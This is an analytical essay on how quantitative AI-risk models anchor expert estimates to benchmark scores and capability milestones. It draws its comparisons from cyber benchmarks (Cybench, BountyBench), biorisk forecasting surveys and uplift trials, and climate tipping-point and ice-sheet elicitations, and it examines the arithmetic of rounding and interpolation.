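Each task is named after the software that contains the flaw, with its rank in brackets. Codex CLI failed the two easiest tasks, 1 and 2, so a strict reading of the experts' question would leave it at the baseline. If the hardest task it solved set its position instead, it would be close to the top.

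An extreme case of uneven results is a system that solves only task 47, the hardest, in which a flaw in PyTorch Lightning lets an attacker run code on someone else's machine. Its ranks total 47, which falls between the sum of the first nine ranks (45) and the sum of the first ten (55), so the rule puts the system at task 9. Rounding down then takes it to agentscope, at place 3, in both versions of the model. The experts who answered for that state imagined a system that solves the three easiest tasks and mostly fails at anything harder, but this system fails those three and solves the hardest.

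A low placement is partly justified, because a single success on a hard task may be luck, or the system may have seen a public report of the flaw during training. But an attacker who breaks in through that flaw doesn't need the system to solve the easy tasks as well. The rule treats the system as equivalent to one that solves the nine easiest tasks, and it's far from clear that the two would be equally useful to a criminal.

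The rule is very strict at the top of the scale. To reach the top anchor, task 47, a system needs the full total of 1,128, the sum of all 47 ranks. A system that fails only the easiest task gets 1,127, which puts it at place 46, and rounding down takes it to task 42 in the human-based model. On Cybench, by contrast, solving 38 of the 42 tasks is enough for the top anchor. The published BountyBench scores cover only 40 of the 47 tasks. If developers keep testing 40, even a perfect score would fall short of saturation under this rule.

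The result for Codex CLI is also fragile. The published scores allow three attempts at each task, which Murray and colleagues note slightly overestimates what the system can do. A system that solves a task on one attempt in three has a 70% chance of solving it at least once in three independent tries. If Codex CLI had failed any one of its three hardest tasks on a single attempt, its place would have dropped to 11 or 12, and both versions of the model would have rounded it down to agentscope.

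Most system cards don't list the individual tasks a model solved, so outsiders usually can't apply the rule to a new system. Murray and colleagues also couldn't find BountyBench results for newer models, so their estimate of late-2025 capabilities combines Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on one benchmark with an older OpenAI system on the other. The combination is reasonable because an attacker could use both, but it probably understates what the best systems could do by then. The team says it may run such tests itself in future.

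### Two places for one anchor

The appendix gives two different places for librechat, which makes it unclear which anchor to round down to from task 14 in the human-based model. The text puts librechat at place 13, as the hardest of the human experts' anchors below task 14, but the table of anchors puts it at place 16, above task 14.

The ranking contains five flaws in LibreChat, an open-source chat program, at places 7, 8, 13, 16 and 35. The one at 13 lets an attacker crash the program, and the one at 16 lets an attacker delete files. The table names the file-deletion flaw and lists librechat after paddle in order of difficulty, which fits place 16 but not place 13. The table is therefore more likely to be right, but confirming this would require the description that the experts received.

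If the anchor is at 16, the team should have moved Codex CLI down to agentscope, at place 3, under its rule. In the ransomware model, five of the ten factors depend on BountyBench, including the number of attackers and the chance of getting in. The estimates for all five would then have been based on answers for a stronger system than the rule allows, so the human-based estimate for late 2025 would be too high.

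Rounding to the nearest anchor could justify the choice of librechat, since task 14 is two places from librechat, at place 16, and 11 places from the anchor at place 3. But the team rounds down everywhere else. If it had rounded Claude Sonnet 4.5 to the nearest anchor on Cybench, the human-based model would have used Partial Tenacity, at place 24, instead of Primary Knowledge.

The ranking also has two tasks with the same title at places 31 and 45. The title describes a flaw in the program MLflow that lets an attacker write files and run code. The tasks may be two different reports of similar flaws. If so, the language model's ranking reflects a large difference that the titles don't show. The task at 31 is the third of the five human anchors.

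### Splitting the weight between two states

A modeller can spread probability over several states instead of choosing one. Murray and colleagues also suggest this for attackers who use more than one system. For late 2025, the team put 100% on one state.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, at place 20, is 9/13 of the way from Primary Knowledge to Partial Tenacity. A modeller could give Partial Tenacity a weight of 69% and Primary Knowledge 31%. For a single factor with the values p₁ and p₂ at the two anchors, the average is then

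(1 − w) × p₁ + w × p₂, with w = 9/13.

This is the same straight-line interpolation as the one used earlier on the workshop's answers, with places in the ranking on the horizontal axis.

The two methods stop agreeing when the model multiplies factors. Suppose an attack has two steps that depend on the same benchmark, and each step's chance of success rises from 0.2 at one anchor to 0.6 at the next. For a system halfway between the anchors, interpolating each step gives 0.4, and the chance of getting through both is 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16. Giving each state a weight of one half produces

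0.5 × (0.2 × 0.2) + 0.5 × (0.6 × 0.6) = 0.02 + 0.18 = 0.20.

Mixing the states gives a higher result than interpolating each factor first whenever both factors rise. The difference is w(1 − w) times the rise in one factor times the rise in the other, here 0.25 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.04. The gap grows quickly with the number of factors. If five factors on one benchmark each double between two anchors, mixing the states halfway multiplies the harm by 16.5, while interpolating each factor first multiplies it by 7.6.

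The right result depends on what the weights mean. If half of the criminals use the weaker system and half the stronger one, 0.20 is correct, because those with the stronger system have it at both steps. It is also correct if the modeller knows that the system matches one of the two anchors but not which. If the system is halfway between them, 0.16 is the better estimate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is closer to this last case, because the team knew roughly how many tasks it solved and that number lies between two anchors.

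The answer also depends on how the modeller assigns the factors to the benchmarks. Suppose one step depended on Cybench and the other on BountyBench, and the modeller split the weight evenly between the two states of each node. The network has no arrow between the nodes, so the simulation draws a state for each separately. In a quarter of the draws both steps have probability 0.2, in a quarter both have 0.6, and in half they differ. The average product is 0.16, the same as with interpolation. If the modeller is unsure how capable the system is in general, though, a high draw on one benchmark should make a high draw on the other more likely. To represent this, the network would need another node for general ability, with arrows to both benchmarks.

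For a system like Claude Sonnet 4.5, the choice between the two treatments would matter less than the decision not to round the score to an anchor. With the same two factors and a weight of 69% on the upper anchor, interpolating first gives 0.23 and mixing the states gives 0.26, while rounding down gives 0.04 and rounding up gives 0.36.

### Rounding and interpolation on one published factor

These values are invented, and the gap between two real anchors may be much smaller. The cyber report gives simulated experts' values for the ransomware model at only two levels, late 2025 and saturation. For the step of getting into the network, which depends on BountyBench, the most likely chance of success is 66% at task 14 and 77% at task 47.

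With those two values alone, a system at place 30 would get 66% by rounding down and 71% by interpolation. This five-point difference is small compared with the simulated experts' uncertainty, since the middle 90% of their distribution at task 14 runs from 18% to 93%. For the execution step, in which attackers run their code on the victim's machines, the most likely value falls from 61% to 60%, so rounding and interpolation give almost the same answer.

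The choice matters more for the attack as a whole. Its most likely chance of success nearly triples, from 1.6% in late 2025 to 4.4% at saturation, because small gains on several steps multiply. The full model has six more BountyBench anchors between tasks 14 and 47, and their values would narrow the gap. Anyone who has only the printed values must either keep a system at the late-2025 figure until it reaches saturation or draw a straight line from task 14 to task 47.

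### Above the top anchor

Newer systems are reaching the top of the scale. *CyScenarioBench* describes existing cybersecurity benchmarks as gradually becoming saturated across the leading models. It is a working draft from Irregular, a security company with a member who co-wrote the cyber report. Every system that solves 38 or more of the 42 Cybench tasks is placed at the same anchor, Randsubware, at place 38. For a system beyond the top anchors of both benchmarks, the modeller can report only the damage at saturation, which is at best a lower bound.

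A saturated benchmark no longer meets SaferAI's selection criteria, so the team has to find a harder one and ask the experts again.

A harder set of puzzles may not be enough. In the discussion below *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, the critic who preferred one broad question doubted that benchmark scores are very informative about the potential impact of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from 2026. SaferAI's researchers replied that relying on just two cybersecurity benchmarks is probably the main limitation of their approach. They are working on adding tests in which a system has to carry out a longer attack on a simulated network, analysis of the transcripts of those tests, and records of real incidents. A percentage score has an upper and a lower end, but for transcripts and incident records the team would have to decide what counts as a higher or lower result before it could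 choose any anchors.

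## Biorisk forecasts tied to a single capability milestone

Researchers who study whether AI could help someone cause an epidemic have mostly asked experts about a single capability rather than a scale of scores. They ask how likely the harm would be if AI systems had that capability, and compare the answer with a baseline forecast that doesn't mention it. The resulting model has only one estimate besides the baseline. This method suits a field with no agreed ranking of tasks by difficulty, and a harm so rare that few people could say how its probability differs between five levels of skill. But the experts' answer depends heavily on what else they assume about a world where AI has the capability.

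### A fivefold rise at one test result

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) summarises a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 27 reported expertise in both fields. The institute recruited them from leading laboratories, a professional consortium, workshops and think tanks. People who attend workshops on AI and biosecurity may worry more than their colleagues, but the sample is large for this subject.

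Each participant estimated the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, then estimated it again under thirteen scenarios, each assuming that language models had a particular capability. One scenario used the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about practical laboratory problems. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, 57 expert virologists helped develop it. The median expert's estimate rose from 0.3% a year to 1.5% in the scenario where AI matched the best team of virologists on this test.

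Some of the other scenarios raised the forecasts by similar amounts. The experts may have been responding less to any particular test than to the general news that AI had become much better at biology. If so, adding the increases from several milestones would count the same news more than once.

Unlike SaferAI's baselines, the 0.3% leaves AI progress up to 2028 open, so it already includes some chance that the milestone is reached. If p is that chance and r is the risk without the milestone, a consistent forecaster's answers must satisfy

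0.3% = p × 1.5% + (1 − p) × r.

If p is 10%, r is 0.17%, and reaching the milestone multiplies the risk by nine rather than five. The value of p can't be above 20%, because r would then be negative. This is a rough check, since the two medians may come from different people, but it suggests that most of the experts thought the milestone was unlikely by the date in the question.

A single milestone is also of little use for estimating the risk from systems that fall short of it. For a system halfway there, a step function gives 0.3%, a straight line gives 0.9%, and an exponential curve gives 0.67%. The survey answers give no reason to prefer one of these estimates. They also give no basis for choosing an estimate for systems well beyond the milestone, which arrived much sooner than the experts expected.

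### Reached within months

The survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025, according to TIME. Most participants thought AI would not match the best virology team until after 2030. In April 2025, the non-profit SecureBio, working with the institute, found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched that team.

The experts had described a system they believed was at least five years away, and it appeared within a few months. None of them could try it before answering, or check their answers against real attacks as one expert in the Cybench workshop had done for the easiest anchor.

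The dates in the question made this harder. The scenario put the test result in the first quarter of 2026 and the epidemic in 2028. Respondents who expected the milestone after 2030 had to imagine AI progressing much faster than they believed it would, which also implies that the systems of 2028 would be far stronger than the one that passed the test. Part of the 1.5% may therefore be the risk from those later systems. TIME nevertheless reported the survey as showing that human-caused pandemics could be five times more likely than a year earlier, as if passing the test had caused the whole increase.

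A second survey by the institute, reported in Parry, Williams and colleagues' *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, offers a partial check. In late 2025 or soon after, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists estimated the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. This definition is slightly broader than the earlier one, and AI had by then passed the virology test. The median forecast was 0.3%, the same as the earlier panel's forecast without the milestone.

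The first panel may have exaggerated, since people asked to suppose a dramatic result may give it more weight than they would if they heard about it in the news. But the second panel consisted partly or wholly of different people, and some may not have known about or trusted the test result.

Defences may also have improved. In the first survey, the median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required sellers of custom-made genetic material to screen customers and orders. Some AI companies had strengthened their safeguards by the time of the second survey, which could explain part of the lower figure. TIME reported that the institute planned to survey the first panel again, which would be a cleaner test because the same people would answer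 both times.

The estimated risk differs by a factor of three depending on whether these measures are in place, even though the capability is the same. An anchor that specifies only capability can therefore leave out conditions that affect the estimate. As in the Cybench workshop, if a question doesn't mention defences, each expert has to assume something about them.

### Ten percentage points more graduates

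Righetti's (2025) report for the AI policy research organisation GovAI, *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, ties its forecast to a trial result instead of a test score. The forecast assumes that a randomised trial finds that AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates who can make an influenza virus in a laboratory by ten percentage points. It also assumes that AI helps people draw up attack plans that a panel of judges considers satisfactory. The harm is an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people and that one to five people start deliberately, without direction from a state or terrorist organisation.

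Righetti estimates that the yearly probability of an attack causing an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for the final probability directly, but Righetti calculates it from five factors: the number of people with the means, the share who could make the virus, the share who would get past practical obstacles, the share who would try in a given year, and the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic. He then multiplies the result by deaths per epidemic to get expected deaths.

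His summary table gives central values for three groups. Multiplying them yields each group's contribution to the yearly risk:

| Group | People with the means | Could make the virus, baseline → milestone | Would try in a year, per million | Contribution to yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biologists with doctorates | 150,000 | 20% → 40% | 0.3 → 0.3 | 0.12% → 0.24% |
| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 1% → 11% | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.04% → 0.87% |
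| Everyone else | 200 million | 0.1% → 1% | 0.01 → 0.02 | 0.01% → 0.26% |

The contributions add up to 0.17% and 1.4%, slightly above Righetti's own totals, which come from a simulation over the full range of each factor. (The table labels one row as the share of people who would be caught or stopped, but the totals come closest if the figures are the share who get through.)

The milestone specifies only the ten points for graduates, so Righetti had to judge everything else that would change with it, including how people would respond. He doubled the share of biologists who could make the virus and raised the share tenfold for everyone else. He also doubled the share of people in the two less trained groups who would try. Without that last change, the total at the milestone would be about 0.8% instead of 1.4%.

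Righetti defines his milestone for only one size of rise, but an online version of the model lets readers enter their own values. Because the factors multiply, changing only the graduates' rate changes the risk linearly. A rise of five points would give about 1.0%, and 20 points about 2.2%. If the rises for the other two groups changed in proportion, the figures would be 0.8% and 2.5%. Other modellers have to choose a curve, whereas here the model's structure determines the values in between. This may be more credible, since a reader can disagree with one factor at a time. But the relationship is linear only if the same number of people try whatever the size of the rise.

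Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the report and gave their own estimates, with median yearly probabilities of 0.1% without the milestone and 0.6% with it. The summary on GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* web page gives these lower figures as Righetti's own conclusion. One of his main findings depends on which figures are used. He values the extra 12,000 expected deaths a year at about $100 billion, the level that OpenAI's safety framework counts as severe harm. The reviewers' medians imply about 6,000 extra deaths, or $50 billion at the same value per death, which would fall short of that level. Both estimates are small compared with the uncertainty, since Righetti's 90% range for the yearly probability at the milestone runs from 0.15% to 13%.

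Righetti's estimates resemble those of the Forecasting Research Institute, but the two are not independent, because he drew on the institute's survey of the same 46 experts and 22 superforecasters for some of his factors. Murray and colleagues group a report by Halstead and Righetti on AI-enabled computer worms with these estimates for hypothetical test results.

### Three imagined trials and a real one

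Righetti's milestone requires a randomised trial, and researchers have since run a similar one that was easier for the participants. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that 5.2% of the group with language models completed the whole workflow, compared with 6.6% of the other group. These are about four and five people, so the trial could hardly have detected a small effect in either direction.

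Parry and colleagues had asked their 77 forecasters to predict these results. The median forecast was 12% for the internet group and 27% for the group with language models. The virologists were furthest off, with 30% and 40%, and the superforecasters came closest, with 8% and 16%. AI passed a written virology test sooner than forecasters expected, but it helped people in the laboratory less than they expected. A test milestone therefore can't stand in for a laboratory milestone, even if experts attach similar risks to the two.

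The forecasters also considered an imagined repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models, which gave the researchers more than one anchor. The median risk of a large outbreak was 0.3% if 5% of the group with language models succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if 50% did. These answers lie almost on a straight line. Extending a line through the first two gives 1.2% at 50%, close to the forecasters' 1.3%. A single milestone above 5% would have been enough here, although asking about rising success rates may have influenced the answers, as it may have in SaferAI's studies.

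On that line, a ten-point rise in success would take the risk from 0.3% to 0.5%, whereas Righetti's ten-point rise multiplies the risk by almost seven. One reason is that Parry and colleagues count accidents as well as deliberate attacks, and a novice with better laboratory skills doesn't make a professional laboratory more likely to have a leak. The starting success rates also differ, at 5% of novices and 1% of graduates, and Righetti includes help with planning.

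### Multiples and percentage points

Anthropic has expressed uplift as a multiple of the control group's performance instead of a rise in percentage points. Intelligibberish's *AI Labs Grade Their Own Biorisk Homework* (2026) reports that the company's system card sets a fivefold uplift as the threshold for its highest level of concern, without making clear what baseline the multiple applies to. The article is unsigned and is weak evidence about what the system card leaves out, but a multiple is hard to interpret without a baseline, since a fivefold rise could take success from 20% to 100% or from 0.1% to 0.5%.

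In Righetti's baseline, 20% of biologists with doctorates could make the virus, so their success rate can rise fivefold only if all of them succeed. Graduates start at 1%, so they need to reach only 5%. His own milestone raises the graduates' rate elevenfold, to 11%, and the biologists' rate twofold, to 40%. The graduates' rate therefore grows by a larger multiple, although the biologists gain 20 percentage points and the graduates only 10.

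Neither percentage points nor multiples are enough to estimate harm without the size of the group and its starting rate. The expected number of additional capable people is the percentage-point increase times the number of people in the group. Four extra points among 20 million graduates is 800,000 people, while 20 extra points among 150,000 biologists is 30,000. Multiples are easier to compare across trials whose tasks differ in difficulty, which may be why a company would choose them, but they become unstable when hardly anyone in the control group succeeds. In Active Site's trial, four people succeeded in the group with language models and five in the control group, a multiple of 0.8. Three more successes in the group with language models would have raised it to about 1.4.

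The trial's researchers avoided this by pooling all the tasks, and estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). That interval excludes a fivefold uplift on a typical task for the models of mid-2025, but not for newer ones. Parry and colleagues' forecasters thought that even a fivefold uplift, from 5% to 25%, would only about double the risk of an outbreak, so harm can't be assumed to rise by the same multiple as success in a trial.

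### Supposing a system and learning of a score

Experts can understand a question about a future capability in two ways. One is "suppose this system appeared today", with the rest of the world as it is. The other is "suppose we learn that AI has reached this score", in which case the news is also evidence about how fast AI is progressing and what else has changed. Write w for the state of the world, including its defences and who has access to AI. The probability of harm under each reading is then

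- supposing: the sum over w of P(harm | system, w) × P(w)
- learning: the sum over w of P(harm | system, w) × P(w | score reached).

An expert might put the chance that the world will be well prepared in 2028 at 60%, and the yearly risk with the system in use at 0.5% in a prepared world and 2% in an unprepared one. If the expert supposes that the system simply appears, the risk is 0.6 × 0.5% + 0.4 × 2%, or 1.1%. But the expert might also think that fast progress leaves less time to prepare, and that AI would reach the score by 2026 in 40% of the unprepared worlds but only 10% of the prepared ones. On learning that AI did reach the score by 2026, the expert should raise the chance of an unprepared world from 40% to 73%, which gives a risk of 1.6%, even though the expert's views are the same in both calculations. If AI instead reached the score late, after years of work on defences, learning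 this could give a lower estimate than supposing that the system simply appears.

The Forecasting Research Institute's question was closer to learning, because it gave the result a date. But the institute's summaries differ on what the date refers to. One chart caption refers to results "achieved in the first quarter of 2026", while the caption in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a post announcing the study, refers to an evaluation "performed" in that quarter. An evaluation performed in 2026 might reveal a capability that had existed for a year, whereas a result achieved in 2026 sounds like a new advance. Righetti's version is closer to supposing. He defines the milestone by the difference AI makes compared with other tools, and he estimates the risk without any further safeguards.

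Asking experts to suppose that a capability exists today isolates what the AI system contributes. A risk model with separate factors for access and defences needs this, since otherwise an expert may allow for better defences in one factor and the modeller may count them again in another. This kind of question also fits the decision a company makes when it chooses whether to release a finished system into the world as it is. The SaferAI question about the hardest task a system can solve is an example. The drawback is that "today" means the day of the survey, and the answer may be used years later, when attackers have had time to learn and defenders to react.

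Asking experts to suppose they learn that a milestone was reached is better for deciding in advance how to respond to news. A government deciding how worried to be if a developer announces a certain score needs a forecast that accounts for everything the announcement implies. The forecast can also be compared with what the same experts say once the score is reached. However, it is valid only for roughly the date in the question, so an estimate for a milestone reached in early 2026 can't be reused for one reached in 2032. If experts consider the milestone very unlikely by that date, their answers may mostly reflect the scenario they invented to make it possible.

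None of these studies put both wordings to the same people, so nobody knows how large the difference is in practice. The closest evidence comes from the Active Site trial, where forecasters learned a result. Of the 65 who answered again three months later, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. These changes were small, given that the forecasters' median prediction of the main result had been five times too high. Their risk estimates also became much more similar, but they had seen one another's forecasts as well as the result, so it isn't clear which of the two caused this.

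Experts can check estimates for existing systems against what has happened, but for epidemics this check is weak. Murray and colleagues point out that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper limit on the risk. That limit is loose, since fifty years without an event would still be compatible, at the 95% level, with a yearly risk of almost 6%. It would take about 90 years without an event to favour the institute's figure of 0.3% over its figure of 1.5% by three to one.

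Earlier steps leave more evidence. Trials can measure laboratory skill, and developers can see some of the people who ask for help. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed five cases in which users hid their countries while asking its model Claude for help enhancing pathogens or toxins. Such cases are evidence about the share of people who would try, one of the least certain numbers in Righetti's model. But they don't show how many other requests went unnoticed, or how many of the five users could have carried out an attack.

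Repeating the same question would show how forecasts change as an imagined system becomes a real one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* does this weekly with AI models as the forecasters, and also has them estimate how the risks would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected. Researchers could later compare those conditional forecasts with the models' forecasts after the advance has happened. The comparison would be hard to interpret if newer models had replaced the old ones by then, because a difference between the forecasts could come from the change of forecaster.

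## Climate experts asked at fixed levels of warming

Climate researchers also ask experts about conditions nobody has observed. They usually fix an amount of warming, much as AI modellers fix a benchmark score, and ask what would follow from it. Three of these elicitations left different amounts of the temperature scale for others to fill in. In one, each expert covered a continuous range of temperatures. Another used three broad bands of warming, and the third used only two temperatures.

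### A whole curve from each expert

The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation is a system of currents that carries warm surface water north, where it sinks and flows back south at depth. Its collapse could cool the North Atlantic region by several degrees. *Expert judgements on the response of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (Zickfeld, Levermann and colleagues, 2007) reports interviews with 12 leading climate scientists. Most of the interviews lasted five to seven hours. One of the 12 was also a co-author, but he gave his answers before seeing anyone else's.

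The interviewers asked each expert for the smallest and largest warming they considered possible between 2000 and 2100. Most chose the range of about 1 to 6 °C published by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research. The experts then judged, across their own range, the probability that the circulation would collapse by 2100 or that a collapse would be unavoidable by then. This produced one curve per expert, so the researchers did not need to estimate values between the experts' answers.

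Eleven experts answered, and three of them considered a collapse impossible at any warming in their range. Most of the others gave probabilities that rose steeply with warming. At 2 °C, four experts put the probability at 5% or more. At 4 °C, three put it at 40% or more. At 6 °C, four put it at 50% or more, including two at 90%. Answers for 6 °C ranged from zero to 90%, a wider spread than the Cybench workshop produced for its hardest task.

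Zickfeld and colleagues could check some of these curves because they had also asked how much the circulation would weaken by 2100 if carbon dioxide were on its way to four times its pre-industrial level, a scenario that also implies 4 °C of warming in 2100. Nine experts' answers were reasonably consistent. Two others had given a collapse a much lower probability in the weakening question than on their curves. They may have meant that a collapse would be unavoidable by 2100 but not yet complete. When asked, one of the two could not readily reconstruct his thinking and the other sent no correction.

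A second check came from the experts' sketches of the circulation's future strength, one for a doubling of carbon dioxide and one for a quadrupling. Both scenarios follow the same path for the first 70 years, so the sketches should have matched over that period, but some experts drew somewhat more weakening under quadrupling. They couldn't see their earlier sketch while drawing the later one, and Zickfeld and colleagues treat the mismatch as a rough measure of the error in such answers. SaferAI's human experts received all five task descriptions at once, so their answers don't allow a comparable check.

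Experts also interpolate when they answer. Zickfeld and colleagues asked how much the North Atlantic region would cool and its sea level would rise if the Atlantic overturning circulation collapsed completely or weakened by 30%. For the 30% case, many experts scaled down their cooling estimate proportionally, and most of those who estimated sea level rise multiplied their collapse estimate by 0.3. The researchers therefore learned little from the 30% question about the shape of the relationship, except that these experts were willing to assume it was linear.

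### Three bands of warming and two probabilities

Kriegler, Hall and colleagues (2009), in *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system*, asked about more events at fewer levels of warming. Their computer questionnaire covered seven possible tipping events, and the paper concentrates on five: shutdown of the Atlantic circulation, melting of the Greenland ice sheet, disintegration of the West Antarctic ice sheet, dieback of the Amazon rainforest, and a lasting shift towards El Niño conditions in the Pacific. Of the 52 scientists who took part, 43 gave probabilities, each for the events they felt able to judge. Between 10 and 16 of them answered for each of the five.

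The anchors were three bands of warming between 2000 and 2200: below 2 °C, 2 to 4 °C, and above 4 °C. For each band, each expert gave a lower and an upper probability that the warming would trigger the event, meaning start the change or make it inevitable. The two numbers work like betting prices. An expert who answers 20% and 60% would pay up to 20 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the event happens, but would sell one only for 60 cents or more. At prices in between, the expert knows too little to bet either way.

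All but one of the experts gave lower and upper probabilities that rose from each band to the next. Zeros made up 71% of the lower probabilities in the low band, 33% in the middle band and 10% in the high band. Kriegler and colleagues also combined the answers into a lower bound on the probability that at least one of the five events would be triggered. With equal weight on each expert, the bound was 10% in the low band, 36% in the middle and 69% in the high. When they let the weights vary widely, because they didn't know whose judgement was best, the bounds fell to 0%, 16% and 56%.

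A third of all the experts' probability intervals covered at least half of the scale from 0 to 1, and different experts' intervals were often far apart. For Greenland, some upper probabilities reached 90% even in the low warming band, while one expert thought people would probably still be able to prevent the melting in 2200, however much the planet had warmed.

Part of this width may come from the bands themselves, as Kriegler and colleagues point out, since a band contains many possible temperatures. Greenland is a good example. The IPCC's estimate at the time was that the ice sheet would begin to lose more ice by melting than it gains from snow at some point between 1.3 and 4.0 °C above the temperature of 2000. Suppose an expert considers every value in that range equally likely, and assumes that passing the point triggers the melting. The probability of having passed it is then

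- at 2 °C: (2 − 1.3)/(4 − 1.3) = 26%
- at 3 °C: (3 − 1.3)/(4 − 1.3) = 63%
- at 4 °C: 100%.

This expert is certain of the probability at any given temperature, but could only answer "26% to 100%" for the middle band. A reader could easily mistake that interval for near ignorance. Asking for the probability at exactly 3 °C would have avoided the confusion, but the probabilities at temperatures on either side would then have to be interpolated.

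For the Atlantic circulation, Kriegler and colleagues report that the answers they collected agree qualitatively with the earlier interviews. In those interviews, the experts who considered a shutdown possible gave probabilities of 0% to 20% for warming below 2 °C, 0% to 60% for 2 to 4 °C, and 5% to 95% above that. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because five people took part in both studies.

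### Ice loss at two temperatures

*Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2019) used the fewest warming levels of these elicitations and has had the most influence on later projections. Bamber and colleagues brought together 22 specialists in two workshops, one in Washington and one near London. They asked how much ice Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica would lose if warming reached either 2 °C or 5 °C above the pre-industrial level in 2100 and stayed there.

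Bamber and colleagues specified temperatures rather than emissions to keep the experts' views on ice separate from their views on how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. At each of two temperatures, experts judged snowfall, surface melt and the flow of ice into the sea for three ice sheets at four dates, which makes 36 quantities per temperature. They gave a median and the 5th and 95th percentiles for each quantity, or 216 numbers in all. This took six to eight hours, and a third temperature would have added 108 more numbers.

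The team weighted the experts by their answers to 16 test questions whose true answers could be determined. Experts got more weight if their stated ranges matched the truth well and were narrow. Only eight of the 22 met the minimum standard for accuracy, and the rest got no weight. A stricter cut-off, chosen to give the best combined score, would have left two. The team also removed the answers of one person who had misread the baseline and another who had used different definitions from everyone else.

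The eight experts' combined estimates of the resulting sea-level rise since 2000, in centimetres, were as follows.

| Year | 2 °C: median (5th to 95th percentile) | 5 °C: median (5th to 95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|
| 2050 | 10 (1 to 27) | 12 (1 to 38) |
| 2100 | 26 (3 to 81) | 51 (7 to 178) |
| 2200 | 72 (5 to 231) | 130 (5 to 750) |
| 2300 | 120 (0 to 426) | 225 (14 to 988) |

From 2100 on, the median is roughly twice as high at the higher temperature as at the lower one. The 95th percentile rises by a larger factor, and in 2200 it more than triples between the two temperatures. Bamber and colleagues attribute the long tails to the experts' belief that large instabilities could set in at the higher temperature. The ranges come from the pooled answers, so they reflect both each expert's own uncertainty and disagreement among the experts. Some of that disagreement was about what caused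 the recent ice loss in West Antarctica. Seven experts leaned towards natural variability, seven towards outside forces, and eight gave both equal weight.

### Filling in the scenarios between 2 and 5 °C

Most plausible levels of warming fall between 2 °C and 5 °C. To show results for other temperatures, Bamber and colleagues drew random samples from the distributions for those two levels, paired them, and assumed a straight line between the two values in each pair.

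The width of the resulting range depends on how the samples at 2 °C and 5 °C are paired. In 2100 the standard deviation is 25 cm at 2 °C and 56 cm at 5 °C. Pairing the samples in order, from most to least pessimistic, gives a standard deviation of about 40 cm at 3.5 °C. Pairing them at random gives only about 31 cm, because high values at one temperature are often paired with low values at the other. Pairing in order makes more sense, since someone who expects fast melting at 2 °C will probably expect it at 5 °C too.

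An older survey provides a rough check on the straight line. In 2012, experts estimated ice loss up to 2100 for warming of about 3.5 °C, halfway between the later anchors. Their median was 29 cm of sea-level rise and their 95th percentile was 84 cm. On a comparable basis, which leaves out the rate of loss already under way in 2000–2010, the later medians were 18 cm and 43 cm, so the line gives 30.5 cm at the midpoint. The later 95th percentiles were 73 cm and 170 cm, which gives 121.5 cm. The medians agree well, but the older 95th percentile is well below the line. Bamber and colleagues warn against comparing the surveys directly because the questions and temperature scenarios differed. They also conclude that experts had come to expect a stronger response from the ice since the older survey. The comparison therefore can't distinguish a curved relationship from a change in expert opinion.

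The IPCC used the estimates in its sixth assessment report of 2021. One chart, which shows when sea level will pass given heights, takes its expert-judgement figures for the ice sheets directly from Bamber and colleagues. For its main projections, the IPCC gave ranges for all its emission scenarios using only processes in which it had medium confidence. It added wider ranges, which also drew on expert judgement and on a theory that tall ice cliffs can collapse, for one scenario with low emissions (SSP1-2.6) and one with very high emissions (SSP5-8.5). These two scenarios are close to the 2 °C and 5 °C anchors, so the IPCC avoided the interpolation problem. The scenarios in between have no wider range, so a reader could wrongly conclude that the less understood processes matter only at the extremes.

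*The Framework for Assessing Changes To Sea-level (FACTS) v1.0* (Kopp, Garner and colleagues, 2023) describes a modular program whose projections closely follow those of the sixth assessment. One module contains the estimates of Bamber and colleagues. An entry in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of FACTS* lists a new interpolation scheme for intermediate emissions, so the module can take a temperature path as input. The entry doesn't specify the shape of the curve. Estimates at only two levels of warming can't determine that shape, so whoever writes such a scheme has to assume one.

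The straight line that Bamber and colleagues used between their two warming scenarios can be applied to RCP4.5, an older scenario with moderate emissions. Its median projection for the last two decades of the century is 2.4 °C of warming, which is 19% of the way from the experts' lower scenario (an average of 1.9 °C over those years) to their higher one (4.5 °C). If samples from the two scenarios are paired in matched order, the ice sheets' contribution to sea level in 2100 has a median of 31 cm and a 95th percentile of 100 cm. Rounding down to the lower scenario would give 26 cm and 81 cm.

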